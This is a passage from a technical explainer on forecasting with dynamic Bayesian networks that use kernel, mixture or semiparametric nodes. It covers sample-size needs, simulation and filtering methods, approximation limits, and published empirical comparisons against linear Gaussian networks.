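With 10,000 rows, hill-climbing started with five unconnected kernel nodes. The first four steps added the four correct arcs and raised the average log score on the new rows from −12.20 to −7.14. The last two steps changed A and D to linear nodes, which raised the score by less than 0.003. A kernel node with few parents and that many rows fits a straight line almost perfectly, so switching mainly made the network simpler here.

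Even with the right arcs and node types, the network lost 0.15 nats per row against the true model, so its density for an outcome was typically about 14% lower. This loss comes from estimating the node distributions, and the normal rule's wide bandwidths probably account for much of it. On a nearly identical problem with 10,000 training rows, Alejandre and colleagues (2026) found a loss of 0.19 nats for kernel nodes with the normal rule and 0.04 for mixture nodes.

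The later study also casts doubt on the perfect graph. The table above shows results from one training set of each size, while Alejandre and colleagues drew ten. In a graph with only four arcs, their normal-rule kernel networks had a median of 4 structural errors with 10,000 rows and 5.5 with 100,000. Scutari had warned that more flexible nodes can lead to overfitting, instability and difficult tuning, although he found the accuracy of the hybrid networks encouraging.

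A network can also predict well with the wrong arcs. On another five-variable problem with 100,000 rows, kernel networks with the normal rule had a median of 0 structural errors and lost 0.14 nats per row, while networks with mixture nodes had a median of 6 errors but lost only 0.02. In 12 of 45 settings, the normal rule alone found the best graph, but it never had the best density in those 12. A forecaster who cares only about the predictive distribution can accept some wrong arcs, but shouldn't then interpret the graph as causal.

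Atienza and colleagues also tested semiparametric networks on data that meet the classical assumptions, drawn from four published Gaussian networks with 44 to 107 variables. Overall, the semiparametric networks did not differ significantly from Gaussian ones learned by the same kind of search. However, the test compared ranks and ignored the size of each loss, and some losses were large. With 200 rows from a 46-variable network, a search that started from kernel nodes scored 2.6 nats per row worse than a Gaussian network chosen by BIC. Starting from linear nodes avoided this loss. With 10,000 rows, the kernel start was within 0.07 nats of BIC on all four networks. For a short record, it is therefore safer to start with linear nodes and let the search replace them where the data support it.

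Finally, the researchers compared networks on 28 real data sets with 106 to 19,020 rows. Networks made entirely of kernel nodes and semiparametric networks both gave significantly higher log-likelihoods to left-out rows than Gaussian networks did. The first two types did not differ significantly from each other, and on about half of the data sets the semiparametric search chose a kernel for every node. These results show that real data often depart from the linear Gaussian form enough to affect how well a network fits. The researchers chose the left-out rows by cross-validation and did not predict later values from earlier ones, so the comparison did not test forecasting.

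### How many rows a kernel node needs

A kernel node is more flexible than a parametric model, but its error falls more slowly as the sample size N grows. With the best possible bandwidth, the average squared error of its density estimate shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(d+4)), where d is the number of variables in the density, counting the child and its parents. The error of a parametric model shrinks in proportion to 1/N, unless the model has the wrong form, in which case the error stops shrinking at some point, however much data arrive.

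The formula leaves out constants that depend on the true density, but it shows how quickly the data requirement grows with the number of variables. If 1,000 rows are enough to estimate a density of one variable, then, ignoring the constants, the same accuracy for d variables takes 1000^((d+4)/5) rows.

| Variables in the density | Rows for the same accuracy | Length of a daily record | Growth in data needed to cut the error tenfold |
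|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 years | 18 times |
| 2 | 4,000 | 11 years | 32 times |
| 3 | 16,000 | 43 years | 56 times |
| 5 | 250,000 | 690 years | 180 times |
| 10 | 250 million | 690,000 years | 3,200 times |

For a parametric model of the right form, ten times as much data cuts the error tenfold in any number of dimensions.

The graph reduces the data needed because each node's density includes only the child and its parents. A kernel estimate for ten variables at once (the bottom of the table) would need 250 million rows of data. If no node has more than two parents, the largest density has three variables and needs about 16,000 rows. In the 1990s, splitting a probability table in two also reduced the data needed, but it approximated the node's distribution. Leaving out arcs requires no approximation if those dependencies really are absent.

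Alejandre and colleagues compared their networks, which had mixture nodes, with a single mixture fitted to all the variables at once. On one 15-variable problem with 200 rows, the network's loss was 1.8 nats per new row and the single mixture's was 6.7. With 100,000 rows, the losses were 0.14 and 0.83, so the network was still much better even though its learned graph was quite inaccurate, with a median of 25 structural errors.

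This advantage is harder to keep with time series, because every added lag is a candidate parent. If the demand node used seven lags of both temperature and demand, along with today's temperature, its density would have 16 variables and, by the same formula, need 10¹² daily rows. A linear equation with those 15 parents has 17 parameters, which two years of data can estimate reasonably well. A semiparametric network can use linear equations for nodes that need many lags, and kernel estimates for nodes that have one or two parents and either a clearly curved relation or lopsided errors.

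## How are forecasts computed once there is no closed formula?

A mean and a variance are enough to forecast at any horizon with a linear Gaussian network, but not with a kernel network. The kernel network's first step still has a formula because the parents' values are known, but the second step has to start from a distribution over those values.

### Where the formula stops

Write xₜ for all the variables in slice t, and let the Markov order be 1. (For a higher order, x holds the last few slices together.) If p(xₜ₊ₖ | past) is the predictive distribution k steps ahead, the distribution one step further on is

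p(xₜ₊ₖ₊₁ | past) = ∫ p(xₜ₊ₖ₊₁ | xₜ₊ₖ) p(xₜ₊ₖ | past) dxₜ₊ₖ

The integral averages the network's one-step rule over everything that might have happened by step k. With linear Gaussian nodes, the forecast stays normal at every step. With a mixture of linear equations whose weights are constant, the integral still has a closed formula, but the number of components is multiplied by the number of equations at each step. With three equations, the forecast after ten steps is a mixture of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 normal distributions.

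At a kernel node, the weights depend on the previous value. For a single series with untilted kernels, the two-step forecast is

f₂(y) = Σⱼ Wⱼ φ(y; yⱼ, g), with Wⱼ = ∫ wⱼ(x) f₁(x) dx

where f₁ is the one-step forecast. The weight wⱼ(x) has a sum of N bell curves in its denominator, and no standard formula gives the integral of a bell curve divided by such a sum.

A computer can still do the integral numerically in small cases. Take the three-transition example again (−1 to 2, 0 to 0 and 1 to 2, with bandwidths of 0.5), starting from 0.9. One step ahead, the forecast has probability 0.832 in the peak at 2 and 0.168 in the peak at 0. Numerical integration shows that a series in the peak at 2 moves to the peak at 0 with probability 0.014, while a series in the peak at 0 stays there with probability 0.567. Two steps ahead, the peak at 0 therefore has probability

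0.832 × 0.014 + 0.168 × 0.567 = 0.107

The peak at 0 has a probability of 0.073 three steps ahead and 0.032 in the long run. The sliding-window shortcut, which starts the second step from the one-step mean of 1.66, would give this peak a probability of only 0.01, because it leaves out every path that passes through 0 on the way.

Two integrals were enough here because there are only two peaks and they stay in place. A record of 730 transitions needs about 533,000 integrals, which is still manageable. Tilted kernels also move the peaks. With ten variables, each integral has ten dimensions, and a grid with 20 points per dimension would have about 10¹³ points.

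### Simulating paths

Simulation avoids the integral. For the temperature and demand network with kernel nodes, one simulated future takes these steps:

1. Start from today's observed temperature and demand.
2. Simulate temperature before demand, because each node needs its parents' values.
3. For temperature, pick a stored day with probability equal to its kernel weight.
4. Draw a value from that day's component of the forecast.
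5. Do the same for demand, with weights that depend on the previous demand and on the temperature just drawn.
6. Treat the simulated pair as the present and repeat steps 3 to 5 until the horizon.

The result is one path. The program then returns to step 1 and simulates another, with new random numbers.

A simulated path starts at 0.9, where the three transitions have weights 0.001, 0.168 and 0.832. Laid end to end, these weights cover the interval from 0 to 1, so a random number between 0 and 1 picks a transition. A draw of 0.12 falls on the transition from 0 to 0. A normal draw of 0.8 standard deviations then gives the next value, 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. From 0.4 the weights are 0.016, 0.589 and 0.395. A draw of 0.70 picks the transition from 1 to 2, and a normal draw of −0.6 standard deviations gives 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.7. The path is 0.9, 0.4, 1.7.

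The share of paths that meet a condition estimates its probability. The condition can involve several days at once, such as demand exceeding capacity at least once next week. Separate forecasts for each day can't provide that probability. Each path also preserves relations between variables, such as high demand on cold days, unlike the method used for the sleep-apnea data.

If an event has probability p, the standard error of its estimate from M paths is √(p(1 − p)/M). For a 1% event this is about 0.3 percentage points with 1,000 paths and 0.1 with 10,000, so an estimate from 1,000 paths could easily come out at 0.7% or 1.3%. Rarer events need more paths, since a one-in-1,000 event appears in none of 1,000 paths about 37% of the time. Cutting the error by a factor of k takes about k² times as many samples. Kiærulff recommended sampling for long-range forecasts in 1992 and pointed out its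 computational demands.

The number of variables affects the time per path but doesn't appear in the formula for the standard error. For a two-year record, 10,000 paths of 14 days through two kernel nodes take about 204 million kernel evaluations, which is little work for a modern computer. Mixture nodes with 20 components would need 5.6 million evaluations.

Calculating the last step instead of simulating it often gives the same precision with fewer paths. For each simulated temperature, the program can compute the exact probability that demand exceeds 50 gigawatts, then average these probabilities instead of counting paths. In the linear Gaussian version of the network, where the chance of exceeding 50 gigawatts tomorrow was about 2%, this takes about 6.5 times fewer paths. It also gives a smooth density, which the log score requires. Statisticians call the technique Rao-Blackwellisation.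 *Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filtering for Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Doucet, de Freitas and colleagues, 2013; first published in 2000) applies it to networks with hidden variables.

### When part of the present is missing

Suppose that the thermometer broke a week ago but the demand meter still works. Nobody knows today's temperature, so the paths have no starting point. The forecaster first has to estimate the temperature from the demand readings. This is called filtering, and it alternates between two calculations:

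p(xₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) = ∫ p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) p(xₜ₋₁ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) dxₜ₋₁

p(xₜ | y₁, …, yₜ) ∝ p(yₜ | xₜ) p(xₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the hidden variable, y is the measured one, and ∝ means that the result is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The Kalman filter computes both lines exactly for linear Gaussian models. For most other models, neither line has a closed formula, as *Nonlinear System Identification* (2022) notes.

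A particle filter replaces the distribution of the hidden variable with a cloud of possible values, called particles. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Particle Filter Made Simple*, gives a step-by-step account. For each new measurement, the most common version works as follows:

1. **Predict.** Move every particle one step forward by a random draw from the network, as in path simulation.
2. **Weight.** Multiply each particle's weight by the density that the network gives to the new measurement if that particle is right.
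3. **Normalise.** Divide the weights by their sum.
4. **Resample.** Draw a new set of particles from the old one, with probabilities equal to the weights, and give them all equal weight.

In the earlier Kalman filter example, a forecast of 4 and a reading of 2, each with variance 1, gave an exact mean of 3. Suppose five particles land at 2.8, 3.6, 4.1, 4.5 and 5.3 after the prediction step.

| Particle | Relative density of the reading | Weight |
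|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 0.726 | 0.62 |
| 3.6 | 0.278 | 0.24 |
| 4.1 | 0.110 | 0.09 |
| 4.5 | 0.044 | 0.04 |
| 5.3 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The weighted mean is 3.19, which is reasonable for five particles. But one particle has most of the weight, so the effective sample size, 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, is only 2.2.

Without resampling, the weights become more uneven with each measurement until one particle has nearly all the weight. Resampling removes unlikely particles and duplicates likely ones, so the particles become less varied. Many programs therefore resample only when the effective sample size falls below a set fraction of the number of particles, a rule that *A review of sequential Monte Carlo methods for real-time disease modeling* (2024) describes. Once the filter has processed the latest measurement, a simulated path starts from each particle.

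In a kernel network, step 2 evaluates the demand node's density for each particle, which requires stored days with both temperature and demand recorded. A particle filter can therefore still work if the thermometer broke last week, but the demand node can't learn how demand depends on a variable that nobody has ever measured.

### Weight collapse

The prediction step does not use the new measurement, so a surprising measurement can leave most particles in the wrong place. Doucet and colleagues derive the best alternative, which uses the new measurement when drawing each particle, but note that it often takes too much computation.

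The problem grows quickly with the number of hidden variables. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, simulated a state of d independent normal variables, each measured once with normal noise of the same size. They used 316 particles for 10 variables, 17,676 for 50 and 100,000 for 100, and repeated each setting 400 times. Even with more particles, the largest single weight moved toward 1 as d grew.

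The logarithm of a particle's weight is a sum with one term per measured variable. With d variables, its standard deviation in this set-up is √(2.5d), which is 5 for 10 variables and 15.8 for 100. A particle whose log-weight is one standard deviation above another's gets about 150 times the other's weight with 10 variables and about 7 million times with 100. Bengtsson and colleagues conclude that the number of particles needed to avoid collapse grows roughly exponentially with the dimension. Heavy-tailed noise slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

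A particle filter doesn't have to sample every hidden variable. If some are linear Gaussian given the rest, each particle can hold values for the rest and run its own Kalman filter for the linear ones. Doucet and colleagues show that this never increases the variance of the weights. The method suits semiparametric networks, but only if the sampled variables don't depend on the linear ones, so a hidden linear variable can't be a parent of a kernel node.

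Path simulation from a fully observed present has no weights, so it can't collapse in this way, however many variables the network has.

### Nonparametric belief propagation

A particle filter works forward in time. If last Tuesday's missing temperature reading turns up today, it also changes what one should believe about Monday. Belief propagation handles such cases by passing messages in all directions along the links of the unrolled network. The message from variable s to its neighbour t summarises what s and everything behind it imply about t:

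mₛₜ(xₜ) = ∫ ψ(xₛ, xₜ) × [product of the messages into s from its other neighbours] dxₛ

where ψ is the part of the model that links the two variables. In the nonparametric version, each message is a set of weighted samples smoothed by bell curves.

Multiplying messages is difficult because the product of d mixtures of N bell curves each is a mixture of Nᵈ bell curves, as *A Low Density Lattice Decoder via Non-Parametric Belief Propagation* (2009) points out. Three messages of 100 components each give a product with a million components. The usual remedy is to draw a limited number of samples from the product, one message at a time, and smooth them into a mixture again. *Pull Message Passing for Nonparametric Belief Propagation* (2018) identifies this sampling as the slow step and replaces it.

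The method therefore approximates each message by a finite sample, and the smoothing blurs the result slightly each time. Loops in the network add another error, because the same evidence can reach a variable by two routes and be counted twice. Even the small temperature and demand network has loops, since yesterday's temperature is linked to today's demand through both today's temperature and yesterday's demand.

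Kernel nodes don't fit the standard version, which needs ψ to be a mixture of normal distributions. A kernel node is a ratio of two such mixtures, which is not itself a mixture. *Kernel Belief Propagation* (2011) reports no known method for using the ratio in this way. A variant that represents messages by particles can use the ratio because it only has to evaluate it at given points.

### Kernel versions of Bayes' rule

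Fukumizu, Song and Gretton (2010), in *Kernel Bayes' Rule*, avoid both densities and sampling. They start from a training record of N states with their measurements, and represent the distribution of the hidden state by one weight per stored state. Each new measurement changes the weights through matrix calculations:

μ = (G + NεI)⁻¹ G₊ (G + NεI)⁻¹ G α

α′ = ΛH((ΛH)² + δI)⁻¹ Λk

α holds the current weights and α′ the new ones. G contains the kernel similarities between all pairs of stored states, H those between stored measurements, and G₊ those between each stored state and the successors of the others. Λ is a diagonal matrix with the entries of μ on its diagonal, and k lists how similar the new measurement is to each stored one. The first line moves the distribution one step forward, and the second updates it with the new measurement.

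The small constants ε and δ keep the matrix inversions stable but introduce some bias. The distribution can place weight only on states in the record. Inverting the matrices directly takes work proportional to N³, but using approximate matrices considerably reduces the work per step.

The main drawback for forecasting is that the method estimates averages of certain smooth functions, not probabilities. Some weights can be negative, and Fukumizu and colleagues acknowledge that intervals are not straightforward to obtain. The method's guarantees don't cover the chance that demand exceeds capacity, because that chance is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1.

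Negative weights also make the calculation unstable. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Importance Weighting Approach in Kernel Bayes' Rule*, set them to zero partway through, and their version did better than the original rule on every benchmark they tried. Johno, Nakamoto and Saigo (2015), in *Remarks on kernel Bayes' rule*, show a more fundamental problem, that the original rule sometimes gives unnatural predictions, which they attribute partly to assumptions that don't hold in general.

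### Exact answers from a network of tables

If the modeller divides every variable into classes, the integral becomes a sum that a computer can calculate exactly. Kiærulff's 1992 scheme calculates such sums over a window of a few time slices. To move the window forward, it adds a new slice and sums over all the values of the oldest one. It keeps only a table of the joint probabilities of the variables that link the old slices to the new ones, which he calls the interface.

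With temperature and demand each divided into seven classes, the table has 49 entries. With ten linked variables, it has 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, which take up 2.3 gigabytes at eight bytes each. If the network also uses a second lag, the table can need 7²⁰ entries, about 8 × 10¹⁶, which no computer can hold in memory.

This growth occurs even when the graph is sparse. Suppose three regions have independent demand today, and tomorrow's demand in each region depends on its own demand today and on that of the region to its west. Tomorrow, demand in the western and middle regions will already be related, because both depend on today's demand in the west. A day later, today's western demand also affects the eastern region, so all three are related. Unless a network consists of parts that never interact, unrolling it soon links nearly all the variables of a slice, and their joint distribution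 no longer splits into smaller tables.

Kiærulff knew that interface tables could become "unmanageably large". He suggested leaving out some of the links between interface variables and asked how large the resulting error would be and whether it would fade over time.

### Cutting the slice into clusters

*Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013, first published in 1998) describes a method that sorts the variables into clusters and treats the clusters as independent at the start of each step. The method then computes the joint distribution of the next slice exactly, including any new dependence between the clusters, updates it with new observations, and keeps only the joint distribution within each cluster. Two clusters of five variables with seven classes each need 2 × 7⁵ = 33,614 entries, compared with 282 million for the full joint distribution.

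Each cut adds an error, but the randomness of the process makes old errors fade. Suppose that demand is either high or low. After a high day, the next is high with probability 0.9 and low with probability 0.1. After a low day, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Whatever today's state, tomorrow's distributions share at least min(0.9, 0.2) + min(0.1, 0.8) = 0.3 of their probability. Boyen and Koller call this overlap the mixing rate, γ, and prove that each step multiplies the error by at most 1 − γ. They measure the error by the average log score that the approximation loses. If each cut adds at most ε, the expected error after any number of steps is at most

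ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ

With γ = 0.3 and 0.01 nats per cut, the expected error never exceeds 0.033 nats.

The guarantee is much weaker for clusters that interact. If each cluster depends on at most r clusters and influences at most q, the proven rate is (γ/r)^q. For a model of freeway traffic with ten variables in two clusters, this came to 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the bound was 25 million times the error per cut. The actual errors were tiny:

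| Clusters in the traffic network | Average error, in nats | Speed compared with exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5, following the network's structure | 0.0006 | 15 times faster |
| 3 + 2 + 4 + 1, splitting those two further | 0.015 | 20 times faster |
| 3 + 3 + 4, ignoring the structure | 0.13 | 20 times faster |

The theorem ensures that the error stays bounded, but only a test against exact results can show whether it is small. Boyen and Koller's rule for choosing clusters forbids contemporaneous arcs between clusters, so temperature and demand would have to be in the same one. The sleep-apnea forecasts in effect gave each variable its own cluster.

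The analysis also covers forecasting. A forecast from a fully observed slice starts with no error, but no new observations arrive to correct it. In the tests, observations usually lowered the error considerably. The proofs assume a finite number of states, so they don't directly cover kernel nodes.

Particle filters need many samples, and Boyen and Koller's method needs small clusters. *Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2014) reviews factored particle filtering, which combines the two methods by keeping a separate set of samples for each cluster.

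### What the hardness results imply

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast for every network would also solve a large class of problems for which most computer scientists expect no fast method. Three years later, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximation is NP-hard too. Unless those other problems have fast solutions, no fast method can guarantee, for every network, an estimate of a conditional probability to within any fixed error below one half. *Relational Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2011) gives the hardness of inference as the reason people usually use approximations, most often particle filters.

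These results concern the worst case, and the proof for approximation relies on observations that come after the unknown variables in the graph. A program then has to search for values that could have led to those observations. A forecast from a fully observed past has no such observations, because every arc between a known and an unknown value points to the unknown one. Path simulation therefore works for any network in which each node is easy to sample from. About 18,400 paths are enough to estimate any one probability to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of variables.

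That guarantee is for absolute error. If an event has a one-in-a-billion chance, an estimate of zero is accurate to within 1 percentage point but useless to someone who insures against the event. Guaranteeing a small relative error for arbitrarily rare events remains hard. Forecasts conditioned on a future value are also harder to compute. To find the likely temperature on Wednesday given that demand passes capacity on Friday, a program can keep only the simulated paths in which demand passes capacity that Friday. If that happens in 1% of paths, about 100 of 10,000 remain.

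### Errors at longer horizons

Simulating more paths reduces only the simulation error. If the node distributions are wrong, the simulation converges to the wrong forecast, and an error in one step affects the next.

How forecast errors change over several steps depends on the series. If the true AR(1) weight is 0.8, the estimate is 0.75 and the current value is 5, the forecast mean is too low by 0.25 after one step, 0.39 after two and 0.47 after four. After ten steps it is too low by only 0.26, because the forecasts with the true and estimated weights both return to the long-run average. But in the series xₜ₊₁ = 1 − 2xₜ², errors roughly double at each step at first.

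Direct forecasting fits a separate model for each horizon, which avoids feeding forecasts back in as inputs. For a forecast seven days ahead, each stored case pairs a day's values with those a week later, and the one-step formula for a kernel node applies without simulation. Repeating a one-step model is called iterated or recursive forecasting.

Direct forecasts protect against a missing lag. If demand depends only on its value seven days earlier, a one-step model of order 1 misses this relation, even when applied seven times, while a direct seven-day model captures it. But separate models for each day don't describe the dependence between days, so they can't give the probability of at least one shortage during the week. They also have to leave out contemporaneous parents, such as the temperature on the day being forecast, unless those are predicted too.

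If the one-step model is right, iterating it uses the data more efficiently than estimating the multi-step forecast directly. For the AR(1) series with weight 0.8, the direct estimate of the four-step weight has about 1.6 times the variance of the iterated estimate when the record is long.

Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, split the expected squared error into unavoidable noise, bias from the limits of the model's form, and variance from estimating the model on limited data. Iterated forecasts are usually thought to have more bias and less variance than direct ones. Green and colleagues argue that for linear models the bias is the same, since for every two-step model there is a one-step model with two lags that reproduces it. This does not hold for all linear models. With one lag, the iterated two-step weight is the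 square of the one-step weight, so it can't be negative, while the weight in a direct model can. The one-step model that fits best also may not give the best two-step forecasts. If a series has autocorrelations of 0.8 at lag 1 and 0.5 at lag 2, an iterated AR(1) uses a two-step weight of 0.64, although the best weight is 0.5.

For nonlinear models, they find that either iterated or direct forecasts can have the smaller bias. The series xₜ₊₁ = 1 − 2xₜ² is an extreme example in which iterating is better. A quadratic one-step model, applied twice, gives the exact two-step rule, −1 + 8x² − 8x⁴. The best direct quadratic for two steps ahead is a constant, which explains none of the variance, because the two-step rule is uncorrelated with both x and x² in this series.

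Green and colleagues also compared direct and iterated forecasts on ETTm1, a standard set of readings from electricity transformers. They trained very small neural networks to forecast two steps ahead from the last 50 values, using 50 random starts. The iterated networks had lower average errors but varied more between runs. In their simulations with linear models, noise in the measurements favoured direct forecasts, and randomness in the process itself favoured iterated ones.

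The test covered only two steps ahead and scored only point forecasts. Its iterated networks fed back single predictions, as the sliding window does, so the test doesn't show how simulated paths would compare. For a kernel network, it makes sense to simulate paths and to fit a direct model at the horizon that matters most. If the two predictive distributions differ clearly, the most likely causes are a missing lag and a one-step bandwidth that is too wide.

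## Do these networks forecast better than linear Gaussian ones?

There is only limited evidence that they do. Dynamic networks that switch between several linear equations have given better point forecasts than plain linear Gaussian networks, mainly in one study with three data sets. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for networks with kernel or mixture nodes. The evidence in favour of those networks is about how well they fit densities.

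### What a fair test needs

A test should give the model only the data a forecaster would have had at the time. The standard way is to fit the model on the record up to some date, forecast the next stretch, then move the starting point forward and forecast again. Rangapuram, Gasthaus and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Non-Parametric Time Series Forecaster*, did this with the hourly electricity use of 370 customers. They made seven successive 24-hour forecasts and tuned each model on earlier data. These forecasts cover only one week of the year, though, and a model that does well in that week may do badly in another season.

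The main benchmark should be a linear Gaussian network with the same variables and lags, so that only the node distributions differ. Dagum and Galper's sleep-apnea test had no linear benchmark. The comparison should also include a naive forecast, such as repeating the last value.

The forecast horizon matters because slowly changing series are easy to forecast one step ahead. In *dbnR*, which describes a software package for linear Gaussian dynamic networks, Quesada, Larrañaga and Bielza fitted a network to the temperature of the magnet in an electric motor. The weight on the previous reading was 0.985. They warn that one-step forecasts from such a model can look deceptively accurate, because the model may do little more than repeat the last reading. If the previous reading were the only parent, repeating it would give a root mean squared error just 0.4% above that of the true model. Thirty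 steps ahead the gap would be 11%, which a test is more likely to detect.

The motor example also shows why a test should score the whole distribution, since squared error doesn't measure whether the forecast intervals are too narrow. The package uses the sliding-window shortcut, so its 95% interval keeps the same width from the first step to the thirtieth. With a weight of 0.985, the standard deviation thirty steps ahead should be about 4.5 times as large as one step ahead. An interval of constant width would then contain the outcome at that step only about 34% of the time.

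Forecasts from neighbouring starting points also overlap. Ten-day forecasts made on consecutive days have nine days in common, so a test that assumes their errors are independent will overstate significance.

### Linear networks that switch with the state

Quesada, Bielza and colleagues (2022), in *Piecewise forecasting of nonlinear time series with model tree dynamic Bayesian networks*, kept linear Gaussian nodes but used several networks instead of one. A regression tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes/no questions about their values, decides which network applies. The method works as follows:

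1. Choose a target variable, such as the temperature of a fluid.
2. For every other variable and every observed value of it, divide the rows at that value and compute how much the division reduces the squared deviations of the target from its group mean. Keep the best split and repeat within each half.
3. Remove splits that help little or leave too few rows in a group.
4. Fit a linear Gaussian dynamic network to the rows in each final group (a leaf), and another to the rows of the group just above it.
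5. To forecast, sort the current state into its leaf and average the forecasts of the leaf's network and the one above. Treat the result as the new state and repeat.

This method is close to a threshold autoregression for many variables, in which a program picks the thresholds. The relations can be nonlinear, and the spread of the errors can differ between leaves. But each leaf network gives a normally distributed forecast for the next step, so the method relaxes linearity much more than normality.

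The splitting rule favors splits where the target's level changes, but a set of linear networks needs splits where its slope changes. The U-shaped demand curve shows this weakness. Take five days with temperatures of −10, 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees and demands of 60, 50, 40, 50 and 60 gigawatts. Two straight lines that meet at 10 degrees fit these days perfectly. The squared deviations from the mean demand of 52 add up to 280. Splitting off the coldest or the hottest day reduces this sum by 80, while a split next to 10 degrees reduces it by only 30. The program therefore splits off one extreme day and then the other. This leaves the days at 0, 10 and 20 degrees in one leaf, where the best linear fit is a flat line that misses the bend.

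Following a single best guess also causes problems near a threshold. If the forecast is just above the threshold, roughly half of the plausible futures fall below it, where a different network applies, but the program uses only the network for values above it. Simulated paths would cover both cases.

The researchers tested the method on three data sets:

- **A simulated furnace.** A system of equations describes fluid flowing through heated tubes that slowly clog with deposits, a process called fouling. The data consist of 1,000 cycles of 100 steps with ten variables. Each forecast started from the first step of a cycle and ran to its end.
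- **An electric motor.** Sensors recorded 69 sessions, which the researchers averaged into 22,247 half-minute rows. They forecast the rotor temperature 20 steps ahead, or ten minutes.
- **The Taiwan stock index.** With 319 trading days from January 2021 to April 2022, the task was to forecast the next day's opening value.

They compared four versions of the model tree network. The tree could target one variable or all of them, and the leaves could share one set of arcs or each have their own. They also tested a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is a neural network that updates an internal memory at each step, and a fuzzy cognitive map, which is a graph of variables that influence one another through weighted links. The table gives the mean absolute error, with the training time in minutes in parentheses.

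| Model | Simulated furnace | Motor | Stock index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian network | 80.2 (8.0) | 1.62 (8.5) | 64.6 (21.1) |
| Model tree, best version | 49.6 (8.3) | 1.48 (36.5) | 55.2 (20.7) |
| Model tree, worst version | 79.5 (32.9) | 1.57 (8.7) | 61.5 (13.7) |
| LSTM | 59.8 (7.1) | 2.29 (2.2) | 77.5 (1.0) |
| Fuzzy cognitive map | 177.3 (59.3) | 2.96 (37.1) | 84.9 (6.6) |

On the simulated furnace, the four versions cut the linear network's error by 1% to 38%. On the motor, they improved on the linear network by 3% to 8%. On the stock index, they improved on it by 5% to 15%, but only one of the four improvements was statistically significant (p = 0.033). Even with no real improvement, four independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. The stock test also lacked a naive forecast, such as using yesterday's closing value to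 predict today's opening value. That closing value was one of the network's inputs and might have done well by itself.

The gain was largest where the process was strongly nonlinear and the forecast ran for up to 99 steps. Learning separate arcs for each leaf made training take about four times as long on the two larger data sets and gave the lowest error only on the motor data. The plain linear network forecast better than the LSTM and the fuzzy cognitive map on both real data sets.

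Quesada and colleagues reported only point forecast errors. Their study is good evidence that dropping the linearity assumption can help, but it can't show whether a more realistic error distribution would also help or whether the forecast intervals were right.

### A linear network over two and a half months

A linear Gaussian network can be useful at very long horizons, even for a process that isn't linear. In *Long-term forecasting of multivariate time series in industrial furnaces*, Quesada, Valverde and colleagues (2021) studied a real furnace that suffers from fouling. As deposits insulate the tubes, operators have to heat the walls more, until the walls near their temperature limit and the tubes need cleaning. Cycles between cleanings lasted 2,073 hours on average, about 86 days, and the operators wanted to know early in a cycle when it would end.

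The data were five years of hourly readings from 226 sensors, which the researchers reduced to 35 variables because many sensors nearly duplicated one another. Of the 22 cycles, 20 were usable. The researchers fitted networks to 16 of these, then used the first few hours of each of the other four to forecast up to 2,000 hours ahead. They repeated this until every usable cycle had been tested. They wanted a mean absolute error below 20, because a larger one could make the cleaning date wrong by days.

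| Markov order | Mean absolute error | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1 | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 16.8 | 9 minutes |
| 4 | 16.0 | 44 minutes |
| 6 | 16.8 | 3 hours 7 minutes |
| 7 | 19.5 | 6 hours 39 minutes |

They also trained a neural network that took 24 hours of readings and forecast the next 24, then used its own forecasts as input. Its error was 4.6 over the first 50 hours, 7.1 over 100 and 14.0 over 250, but 47.4 over 500. The researchers attributed the large increase to a shortage of data, which is plausible with so few cycles. The linear network's error was low in the first days, peaked around hour 400 and fell again towards the end of the cycle.

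The time since the last cleaning, one of the linear network's inputs, helped its forecasts because all cycles follow a broadly similar curve. The researchers found that the order 1 network's forecasts all tended towards the same curve, so forecasting the average of the training cycles might have come close to its error of 17.1. The extra lags of the order 4 network reduced that error by only about 7%. A comparison with the average curve would have shown how much the network added.

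The test was also somewhat easier than real use. Cleaning one section of the furnace disturbs the temperature of its neighbour, and the researchers smoothed out these disturbances before fitting and testing, whereas an operator would have to work with the raw readings. The study included no nonlinear network, so it can't show how much accuracy was lost by assuming linear relations. The loss could be large, judging by the simulated furnace, where the best model tree cut the error by 38%, but the simulation had 1,000 cycles of data and the plant had only 20.

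### Kernel networks have tests of fit but not of forecasting

Most tests of kernel, semiparametric and mixture networks scored rows that the researchers treated as independent, including the October 2026 study by Alejandre and colleagues and the 2021 structure-learning experiments. A higher log-likelihood on such rows doesn't guarantee a better forecast, even if each row contains yesterday's values and today's. The log density of a row splits into two parts:

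log p(yesterday, today) = log p(yesterday) + log p(today | yesterday)

A network's fit to past and present values together depends on how well it models the past values and how well it predicts the present value from them. Only the second part is a forecast score. Suppose yesterday's temperature has a two-humped distribution because the record covers winter and spring, but today's temperature depends on it linearly, with normal errors. A kernel network will fit the pairs of temperatures much better than a linear Gaussian one, but all of the gain will come from modeling yesterday's temperature. The forecaster already knows that temperature, so the gain doesn't improve the forecast.

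A 2021 study of ball bearings by Atienza and colleagues came closer to working with a time series. The data came from PRONOSTIA, a test rig that wears out bearings within hours while two sensors record their vibration. The researchers divided the lives of two bearings into good, average and bad phases and fitted a semiparametric network to each phase. For each moment in the life of another bearing, they picked the network that gave the readings the highest likelihood, then smoothed the result over time. This showed gradual wear in one bearing. In another, the likelihood under the "good" network fell sharply near the end, mostly at the vibration frequencies linked to damage on the inner ring.

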